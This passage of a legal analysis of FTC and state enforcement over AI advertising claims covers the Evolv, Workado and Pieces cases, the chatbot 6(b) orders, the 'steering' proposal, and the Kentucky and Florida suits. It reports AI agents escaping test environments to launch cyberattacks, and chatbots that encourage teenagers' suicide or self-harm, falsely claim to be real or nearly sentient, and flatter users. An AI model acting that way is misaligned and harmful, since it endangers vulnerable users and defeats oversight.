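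Evolv could perhaps have supported either of its main claims at some setting, but it made both at once, and a scanner set to catch more knives also stops more laptops. A chatbot company faces a similar trade-off, since blocking more dangerous answers can mean refusing more harmless questions. If it measures safety at a strict setting but ships a looser one, it likewise lacks support for claiming that the shipped product is as safe as the one it tested.

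The second count concerned Evolv's advertised "third party validation" by a "fully independent" organization, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. This count doesn't depend on how well the scanners work. A chatbot company that can't easily prove its product is safe may be tempted to advertise an outside evaluation instead, but it would have to be accurate about who designed and edited that evaluation.

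Evolv paid nothing, because the FTC had sued under section 13(b), which allows only injunctions. Instead, the settlement gave some schools 60 days to cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had begun with a pilot program of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after deploying the first ones. Presumably the FTC thought those schools had relied more on experience than on advertising.

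Ferguson thought even this remedy put the FTC "on the very edge of its authority." Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel, which she considered a form of redress that section 13(b) doesn't allow. The remedy may also have had little practical effect, since Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that schools stayed with the company. A right to cancel would be even less useful for a free chatbot, because families can already leave whenever they like.

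Evolv softened its claims before the settlement. Truth in Advertising, a watchdog group, found that the company promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later, and "safer zones" by November 2023. The new wording did not make students any safer, but the last version would have given a principal a more realistic idea of what the school was buying.

### What a company agrees to

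The Evolv settlement illustrates the terms the FTC attaches to AI claims. Under the order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, accuracy, false alarms, speed, labor costs, test results or any other material aspect of a product's performance only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. The evidence must be sufficient by the standards of the relevant field, and Evolv must consider it alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence, so it can't pick out one favorable test. The definition drops the word "scientific" from the FTC's usual phrase but keeps nearly all the other traditional wording.

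The order applies to any product Evolv sells, not just the scanner in the complaint. It also lets the FTC watch the company closely:

- Evolv must file a sworn compliance report after one year and report certain corporate changes for ten years.
- For eight years it must give a copy of the order to its directors, its responsible managers and the people who market its products.
- For ten years it must keep records of customer complaints and a copy of every distinct advertisement, holding each record for five years.
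- FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company.

Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as is usual. For a chatbot company, the recordkeeping requirement might matter more than the ban on unsupported claims. The company would have to keep parents' complaints about dangerous conversations along with its advertising from the same period, and the FTC could demand both on 14 days' notice.

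### Claims with a number in them

Three other cases depended on measurements. In one, IntelliVision Technologies advertised that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim, or for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests such software, undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people.

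The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025. The 20-year order restricts what the company can claim about accuracy and about performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. Advertising "zero" bias is reckless because any reliable difference in performance between two groups disproves the claim. But nobody could have checked the company's claim about its training data by using the software, which makes that claim similar to a chatbot company's claims about how it tested a model before release.

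Workado claimed that its detector of AI-written text was "98 percent" accurate. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and alleged that the tool "did no better than a coin toss." Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model only to classify academic writing effectively.

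Workado advertised its tool's accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025), so the claim would have been unsubstantiated even if the tool did much better on student essays than on blogs. Like Firestone, Workado generalized from a narrow test to a broad claim. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it measured its refusal rate on blunt requests for dangerous information and then advertised that rate as if it covered everything a troubled teenager might type.

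The FTC finalized the Workado order in August 2025. The order required the company to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to notify customers about the settlement (Goodman and Metrey, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*, 2025). Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards of evidence for AI claims are "still being developed" but will likely require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

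Texas took a different approach with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI presents as fact.) The two limits are equal, and a doctor could not tell from them how a critical error differs from a severe one.

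The denominator matters even more. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the limit allows about 54 severe errors in total. If it means one per 100,000 sentences, and a summary has 20 sentences, the limit allows about 1,080. Rates this low are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

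Attorney General Ken Paxton's office called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have violated the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement with the state. Texas could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, but Healthcare Dive reported that the agreement was not a financial settlement. Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years.

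Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had accurately stated its hallucination rate and that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The settlement didn't resolve that dispute, so it is weak evidence that the numbers were wrong. It is more useful as a model for a remedy, because Texas required the company to explain what it was counting without having to determine the true error rate or decide what rate is acceptable in a hospital. A state could similarly ask a chatbot company that advertises a percentage drop in unsafe answers to teenagers to explain who decided which answers were unsafe, how it chose the conversations, and whether it counted conversations or single replies.

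### The Rytr reversal

In all of these cases the company had made the questionable claims itself, but the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of giving its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that people could use Rytr's review-writing feature to produce fake customer reviews in bulk, and argued that offering the feature was unfair. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service that generates reviews. Ferguson dissented, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

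A year later, on December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, set the order aside with Rytr's consent. They concluded that the FTC had not adequately alleged any violation of section 5 and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes them objecting to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner." Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what users might do.

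The reversal distinguishes a company that deceives its own customers from one that supplies a tool others might misuse. It doesn't suggest that the FTC has lost interest in deceptive claims about AI, since the agency had finalized the Workado order only four months earlier, also under Chairman Ferguson.

A company that tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers is making a claim to its own customers, so Rytr gives it no defense to a deception charge. It is less clear whether Rytr would help against an unfairness charge. If the FTC argued that a chatbot might harm teenagers, the company would surely cite the case. The FTC could reply that the chatbot's own answers harm the user directly, without anyone misusing the tool against a third party, and it could point to injuries that have already happened. That reply is fairly strong, and it fits Ferguson's vote in the NGL case, where he relied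 on the messages NGL itself had sent rather than on what teenagers might send each other.

State courts don't have to follow the FTC's reversal in Rytr. But Florida courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so OpenAI may well cite Rytr there against the unfairness count.

The decision also makes the other settlements look less permanent. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. An order that only requires a company to have evidence for its advertising seems likely to pass that review, but a ban on offering a product to an age group is more likely to be changed or canceled.

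### How well do the cases fit "safe for teens"?

In the FTC's deception cases, officials could name a task and show the product failing at it. NGL's filter was supposed to stop insults, Evolv's scanner to find knives, and Workado's detector to tell human writing from AI writing. The claims were also absolute or numerical, so a few failures or one measured percentage could contradict them.

The claim "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" doesn't describe a single task. A chatbot might refuse every request for methods of self-harm and still encourage a lonely fifteen-year-old to stop confiding in his parents, and people would disagree about whether that encouragement is a safety failure. The claim is also harder to disprove than a claim to detect all weapons, which is false if the detector misses one knife, because a chatbot could give a dangerous answer and still help keep teens safe.

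NGL's filter was also easier to test than a chatbot. It had to judge short messages that users wrote, and a journalist could check it by typing in a few. A chatbot writes its own messages, often over a long conversation, and a reply that is harmless to one teenager may be dangerous to another because of what he said earlier.

The cases are closer precedents when a company makes a specific claim alongside the general one. NGL is close if the company says its system blocks sexual role-play with minors, while Evolv is closer if it advertises an outside evaluation. Regulators could quote the general promise for context and base their charges on the specific ones, as the FTC did with NGL. A careful company could respond by making only general promises, which would leave parents with less information and the regulator with a harder case.

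Firestone is a better precedent than the AI settlements for a general promise of safety, because the FTC won that case over the words "The Safe Tire." But it differs from a chatbot case because a tire does one job and Firestone admitted that it could not guarantee a tire without defects. None of the AI settlements produced a court ruling on what a safety claim means or how much evidence it needs, so a chatbot company with enough money to litigate would be arguing both questions with little precedent.

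## What has the FTC done about chatbots and children?

The FTC does not appear to have sued any company for claiming that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for children. The closest it has come is a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot, which it sent to the Justice Department in January 2025. Since then it has questioned seven companies about how they protect minors, and it is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers.

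The FTC still pursues false claims about AI. In August 2026, in a case unrelated to children, it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026).

### Snap's chatbot and the outside complaints

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, its messaging app, in 2023. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's risks and harms to young users. The agency didn't publish the complaint, so outsiders can't tell whether it accused Snap of deception, unfairness or both. Snap called the complaint inaccurate and said it identified no tangible harm.

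Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman days later. A referral is only a request that the Justice Department sue, and the department does not seem to have done so.

Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency doesn't have to act. In January 2025, three organizations filed a 67-page complaint against Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). They accused Luka of faking testimonials and of exploiting vulnerable users to sell upgrades. Four months later, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for inadequate age verification. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against Luka.

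In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the FTC about characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as licensed therapists. An investigator could quickly check a claim to be licensed, since a chatbot has no license. Complaints sometimes precede an FTC case, as Fairplay's complaint about the NGL messaging app did.

### Questions for seven companies

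On September 10, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer detailed questions about their chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study. The FTC wanted to know "what steps, if any," the companies had taken to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions. All three commissioners then in office voted for the orders.

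The companies had 45 days to respond, with information going back to January 2022. According to the agency's announcement and a longer account by PPC Land, the questions most relevant to safety claims were these:

- On testing, how does the company look for harmful effects before and after release? The answer had to cover its test protocols, its red-team exercises (in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave), and the protections it considered for each age group.
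- On monitoring, how many complaints does it receive each month about the chatbot's answers, by topic and by users' age? The FTC was especially interested in complaints suggesting that a user was a child or that a minor had come to harm. It also asked for figures on sexual content in answers to minors.
- On age limits, how does the company verify or estimate ages and enforce its rules? What happens when a user types something that suggests he is a child?
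- On statements to users and parents, how does the company use advertising and disclosures to explain what the chatbot does, whom it is for, and what harm it might cause?

The FTC also asked for monthly revenue by age group and for any connection between revenue and the time users spend chatting. It wanted internal studies too, including A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. These studies could reveal whether a company tested a safer version and dropped it because teenagers chatted less.

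An official investigating a safety claim would need much of the same material, namely what the company told parents and what it had tested beforehand. But the FTC did not accuse anyone by issuing the 6(b) orders, and it describes 6(b) studies as having no "specific law enforcement purpose." The companies have to answer, but they don't have to change a product or withdraw an advertisement. If a company admits that it tested nothing, that does not by itself mean it broke the law. To obtain an order against that company, the FTC would have to bring a case and prove a violation.

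Parents may not learn much from the study either. The FTC has to aggregate or anonymize confidential information in any report, so it might disclose that some companies released chatbots without testing them on teenage accounts, but not name the companies.

A report could still help in later cases because it might show what experts consider reasonable testing, the least settled of the Pfizer factors. If the FTC found that five of the seven companies measure how often they mistake a teenager for an adult, a company that did not would have trouble arguing that such measurement was impractical.

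The FTC apparently hasn't published a report yet. PPC Land's July 2026 account of the agency's AI work mentions the orders but no findings. A long wait would not be unusual, because the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

By October 2026, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case asking for protections for children in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They pointed out that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and that a buyer could reverse this. An FTC consent order could have bound the buyer as well, but the FTC's study places no obligations on any company.

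### The 2026 investigation

The investigation the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, is a different kind of inquiry because officials are looking for violations of the law. The agency opened it that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). By October 15, the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

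News coverage connects the investigation to cyberattacks by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that agents escaped from test environments and launched such attacks. The FTC also planned to ask METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC. The FTC has not said publicly what conduct it is examining, and the early reports don't mention children.

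An FTC demand for documents about OpenAI's safeguards could produce test results for parental controls or age prediction, depending on how it was worded. Those results would give the agency the evidence for a substantiation case, even if it was originally investigating something else. But officials may also spend the whole investigation on cyberattacks.

ABC noted that FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, though a first deception under section 5 usually carries none.

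The day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, President Trump hosted executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other technology companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. They promised "four layers of controls and audits." Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. It could gain some legal force if the companies advertise it, because a company that tells customers about audits it doesn't carry out may be deceiving them.

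### The proposed policy on "steering"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some decisions about how a chatbot answers as deception. In its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies advertise their products as tools that try to give the best possible answer, so consumers expect truthful and accurate answers. If a company secretly trains a model to pursue some other goal, the FTC thinks the company is probably misleading those consumers about something that matters to them.

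The FTC calls this steering. One of its examples is a company that trains a model to "correct" facts to make up for historical injustices and doesn't tell users. Ordinary mistakes don't count as steering, because the company was still trying to get the answer right.

The FTC's evidence that companies make this promise includes Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion," according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC also cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers further.

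Much of this is ordinary deception law on implied claims and half-truths. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) thought several elements of the proposal rested on well-established principles, though he objected to others. A company that promised politically neutral answers and secretly slanted them would have little defense. A deception case is much weaker when the company has only said its chatbot is helpful, and the FTC would probably need a survey or expert testimony to show that consumers take that as a promise of accuracy.

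### Why the proposal mentions Colorado

The FTC is also trying to displace state AI laws with the proposal. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to explain how section 5 applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs" (Executive Order 14365). The FTC's main example is Colorado, whose original AI law imposed a broad duty to avoid discriminatory outcomes. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against that law, and a court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it. Colorado replaced the law in May, but the FTC also objects to the new version, which takes effect in January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

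The FTC believes a company can deceive its users by altering its AI's answers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the agency's argument that any state law requiring such deception "obviously conflicts" with section 5 of the FTC Act. Federal law prevails in such a conflict, even though the Act doesn't expressly override state law.

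A company can avoid the deception by telling users what it is doing, which weakens this argument. The FTC accepts clear and prominent disclosure, but not a line in the terms of service. A company could therefore presumably adjust its answers for Colorado, say so on the screen, and obey both laws. The FTC might respond that Colorado's law still frustrates the purpose of section 5, which can be enough for a court to set a state law aside. No court had ruled on the theory when the FTC proposed it.

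The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general told the FTC that it has no power to declare state laws void through a policy statement, and that only Congress or the courts can do so. They also disputed that altering a model's answers makes them less accurate, arguing that every company shapes its model by choosing the training data and making later adjustments.

The proposal threatens suits like Florida's less than it threatens Colorado's law. Florida relies on a general consumer protection statute, which doesn't tell a company what its chatbot must say. Even R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), which shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state AI rules, accepts that states should enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm. State laws written specifically for companion chatbots are more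 vulnerable because some of them affect what a chatbot may say to a child.

### Could a child-safety safeguard count as steering?

The FTC's proposed statement probably wouldn't conflict with most measures that protect children. Spencer Fane reads the proposal as raising no objection when a company blocks illegal content or prevents cyberattacks, which would cover a filter against sexual images of children. The executive order asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to leave child-safety protections alone. That exception doesn't apply to the FTC's statement, though it suggests that the administration wasn't aiming at those protections.

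Many safeguards for teenagers restrict legal and accurate information, however. A chatbot that refuses to tell a fifteen-year-old how many pills are dangerous is not giving the most informative answer it could. The refusal isn't hidden, though, and a user who gets one knows that he hasn't received what he asked for. Most parents would also expect it, particularly if the company advertises protections for teenagers. (The Anthropic phrase that the FTC quotes as a promise of accuracy begins with the word "safe.")

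Hidden safeguards are harder to classify. As an example of steering, the FTC describes a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. A company that considers abortion and gender identity unsuitable subjects for thirteen-year-olds might have the teenagers' version of its chatbot give vague answers about them without saying so. The company would call this a safeguard, but the FTC could call it undisclosed steering. PPC Land points out that the proposal doesn't define where safety training ends and steering begins.

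Age prediction raises a similar problem for adults. If the system misclassifies a 25-year-old woman as a teenager and gives her more restricted answers without telling her, she has reason to believe she is getting the ordinary product. An on-screen notice would largely solve this and let her correct the error.

The law firm ZwillGen raises the case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training a model to resist this could be described as overriding the user's goals or as preventing inaccurate answers. With children, the second description seems right. If a despairing teenager says nobody would miss him and a chatbot agrees, it is going along with the user and getting the facts wrong.

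A cautious company could deal with most of these cases by describing its safeguards plainly and truthfully to both parents and teenagers, which is also compatible with the rest of deception law. "This version limits some answers for users under 18" is a much narrower claim than "safe for teens" and far easier to support.

### The First Amendment objection

Critics argue that the FTC should not decide whether a chatbot's answers are accurate enough. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that developers' choices about what to train a model on and how it should respond are protected expression. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as editorial judgment. They also argue that users have their own right to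 receive the answers.

The three groups ask what would happen if the FTC applied the same policy to newspapers. A newspaper promises to report the truth, and readers rely on that promise. If the FTC decided that the editors had put ideology ahead of accuracy, it could demand different coverage or a permanent disclaimer. The groups also think the FTC has taken one side in a political dispute, because its examples of improper goals are "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices." A later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate change.

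Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) adds that the FTC turned down a similar case in 2004, when critics of Fox News asked it to act against the slogan "Fair and Balanced." Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said that judging the slogan would mean judging the news, which the First Amendment leaves to the public. The article also criticizes the proposal for not identifying any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

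The FTC's case rests on a distinction between the answers and the marketing. It says that a company may give its model other priorities if it discloses them, and that the violation lies in promising one thing and selling another. That has some force, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, as the court in the POM Wonderful case confirmed. But to show that a company broke an implied promise of accuracy, the FTC would often have to decide what the accurate answer was. On a disputed political question that looks very much like the task Muris refused. (Ferguson, who now leads the agency, made a First Amendment objection himself in the Snap matter.)

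This dispute matters less for claims about children's safety than for unfairness cases over what a chatbot said to a child. The three groups accept that the FTC keeps its authority over AI companies' "marketing claims," and officials can test whether parental controls work as advertised without deciding which opinions a chatbot should express. An unfairness case would be more vulnerable to the objection because the government would be challenging the chatbot's answers themselves.

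### Where the proposal stands

The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version since. When the agency asked for comments, it didn't say whether or when it would finalize the statement, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

Even a final statement would create no new legal duty, but it could matter in Florida, where courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of section 5. OpenAI might cite the proposal's position that errors caused by technical limits are not violations in themselves, and argue that a dangerous answer to a teenager is that kind of error. Florida could cite the proposal's warning that a company may deceive people by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes. Florida would have the stronger argument on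 its deception count, because that count concerns what OpenAI told parents about the protections, and OpenAI could have told them about any technical limits it knew about.

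## What do the states allege against chatbot companies?

States have gone much further than the FTC. At least eleven sued chatbot makers in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI, while Florida, California and eight others sued OpenAI. Utah had already sued Snap in June 2025 over Snapchat, including its My AI chatbot. No court appears to have decided any of these suits on the merits, so nearly all the claims in the complaints are still allegations.

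### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that the company or other users have created, such as historical figures and cartoon heroes. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued its operator, Character Technologies, and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. His suit was the first by a state against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the complaint "a template for nationwide state enforcement" because other states can adapt its legal theories to their own consumer and privacy laws.

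The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists the company's safety statements in one place and gives most of the contrary facts elsewhere. Paired up, the main ones are these:

| What the company or its leaders said | Facts alleged against it |
|---|---|
| Shazeer, January 2023: the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed" | Sewell Setzer III, 14, became withdrawn within about two months of starting to use the app, and later died by suicide |
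| Website, early 2024: the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users" | In late 2024 a chatbot encouraged a reporter with a 16-year-old's account to diet to an extreme |
| Website, early 2024: the company would not allow "impersonation of any kind" | Researchers found a chatbot posing as the football player Travis Kelce, which discussed using cocaine with a teenager |
| Chief executive, August 2025: the company aimed at "maintaining a safe environment for all" | Until late 2025, the app accepted whatever birth date a user typed |
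| Chief executive, October 2025: "We need to keep building the safest AI platform on the planet" | Afterward, researchers for *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message |
| Statement to *60 Minutes*, December 2025: the company had "always prioritized safety for all users" | In 2023 Shazeer had described a plan to "launch as fast as we can" |

The impersonation promise conflicts most clearly with the evidence, since the company specifically said it would not allow impersonation and researchers found an example. But the company could reasonably reply that banning something doesn't necessarily mean claiming to catch every violation. The promise comes from a list that also covers drug sales, terrorism and intellectual property, and the list reads like rules for people who create characters. Kentucky could answer that a parent who reads such a list expects the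 banned material to be mostly absent.

Several of the other statements are hard to treat as factual claims. "Should never" describes an aim, and Shazeer's remark about lonely people was a prediction on a podcast. "Always prioritized safety" is riskier because "always" includes the launch. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that, because of unresolved safety concerns, Google had declined to release a similar model that both founders had worked on. Shazeer later explained that large companies worry about products that "can say anything" and that a startup can move faster. Moving fast doesn't prove that the founders neglected safety, but a jury might find it hard to reconcile with "always."

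Juliana Peralta, who was 13, died by suicide in November 2023 after long conversations with the app's characters. She had mentioned her intention 55 times, according to the *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, and the app never notified her parents. This is damning evidence about the product, and it helps show what the company should have known when it made its statements in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't show that those statements were false, because the company could have improved the product in between.

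Kentucky addresses the problem of dates by tracing Character Technologies' announcements. On October 22, 2024, the day Sewell's mother sued, the company announced a suicide-prevention pop-up and model changes for minors. That December it said it would limit minors to characters its staff had reviewed. In March 2025 it introduced a report showing parents how long their teenager used the app and with which characters, but not what they discussed. Kentucky cites a reporter's email from January 2025, a user's report from March and a minor's complaint from June, and argues that the interactions they describe should not have happened if the new controls worked.

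Three incidents are weak evidence of how often the controls failed, since the app had over 20 million monthly users. The public also can't judge how serious the incidents were, because the state redacted the details, as it did with most of its sample conversations. The redacted passages probably include material from the company's own files. If so, Kentucky has evidence that outsiders couldn't get by testing the app.

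The allegation about the parental reports is easier to check. According to a news article that Kentucky cites, a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. A child could also open a new account with a false birth date.

Character Technologies can point to its October 2025 announcement, made before Kentucky sued, that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats. Kentucky objects that minors can still get in by giving a false age, that a replacement feature called Stories includes romance and violence, and that the company could reverse the change at any time. The company also settled several private suits in January 2026.

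### Omissions, and chatbots that claim to be real

The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character Technologies never disclosed eight things, including that its chatbots would have sexually explicit conversations, encourage self-harm and eating disorders, and assure children that the chatbots were real people.

The last of these is legally unusual because the false statement comes from the product itself. Character.AI displays a notice that its characters are not real, but Kentucky alleges that the characters sometimes tell users they are. In one sense the company was selling that pretense, since its help page said that characters "are good at pretending to be real." An adult who signs up for role-play knows that the character will stay in role, and a court might well find no deception there. A lonely thirteen-year-old who asks in earnest and gets a false answer has a much better claim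 to have been misled. Deception law judges a claim from the position of the group it targets, so this part of the case may depend on how far Kentucky can show that the company aimed the app at children.

Kentucky alleges both deception and unfairness in its first count. The unfairness claim covers design choices, such as combining human-like characters with weak age checks. In a separate count, the state accuses the company of exploiting children's data. Kentucky also sued under its data privacy law, which had taken effect eight days earlier, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

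Kentucky's consumer statute lets a court impose a modest penalty of up to $2,000 for each willful violation, a fifth of Florida's maximum. Violating an injunction carries a larger penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Kentucky has asked for an injunction against future "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices," as quoted in Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026).

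That injunction may be the most valuable thing Kentucky can still get, given the company's bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits, but federal law makes an exception for a state enforcing its consumer protection law. Even then, the state generally can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy case.

### Florida's five charges of deception

Florida's suit against OpenAI is broader, partly because ChatGPT does so many things. In its deception count, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of misleading consumers in five ways:

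1. assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe, partly by describing safety as core to OpenAI's mission;
2. claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks, although it often gets things wrong;
3. giving ChatGPT human traits that it doesn't have, through first-person pronouns and emotional language;
4. claiming that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing";
5. failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers.

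Another paragraph accuses OpenAI of withholding information about the dangers to children in particular. It lists self-harm, addiction, cognitive decline, encouragement of violence and requests for sensitive personal information.

Florida's strongest evidence is a set of conversations between ChatGPT and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The state alleges, citing his parents' lawsuit, that the chatbot helped him plan his death and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him.

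Much of the other evidence isn't specifically about ChatGPT. Florida cites a study by psychiatrist Andrew Clark in which, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month in her bedroom without human contact. In a survey, 13% of teenage chatbot users reported seeing suicidal messages. Both figures cover several chatbots, so OpenAI could fairly ask how ChatGPT did on its own.

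OpenAI could also object to the timing. According to Florida, Adam Raine and several others described in the complaint used GPT-4o. Raine died about five months before OpenAI introduced parental controls. The advertising Florida quotes was online in June 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. A conversation with a model from the previous year doesn't show that the advertising was false, even if it shows that an earlier product was dangerous.

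The way the controls work gives Florida better evidence against the 2026 advertising. Besides the problem of unlinked accounts, the state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check. OpenAI would presumably cite its age-prediction system in reply. A court could resolve this narrow dispute with records and test accounts.

Florida's charge about complex tasks has the least to do with children. The state cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," and a study in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of their answers about the news. OpenAI will probably call the Ph.D. line puffery. It does sound like that, but it is also a claim about how knowledgeable the product is.

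**Human traits.** Florida cites Allan Brooks, who came to believe over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged this belief and told him that it was close to becoming sentient. A chatbot's use of "I" seems a weak basis for a deception charge, because most people know they are typing to a computer. The state makes a more careful argument about young users, who may know they are talking to a machine but believe it is aware of them. A chatbot's claim to be almost sentient would encourage that belief far more than its use of "I" would.

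Florida makes specific allegations about testing, though they come mainly from journalists. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it."

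Florida doesn't quote OpenAI telling consumers that its testing was adequate, so OpenAI could argue that it never made the claim. Florida would then need to show that the claim was implied, perhaps by arguing that a company which calls safety "core to our mission" leads people to assume it tests its products properly. That assumption seems natural, but the state may need a survey to prove that people make it.

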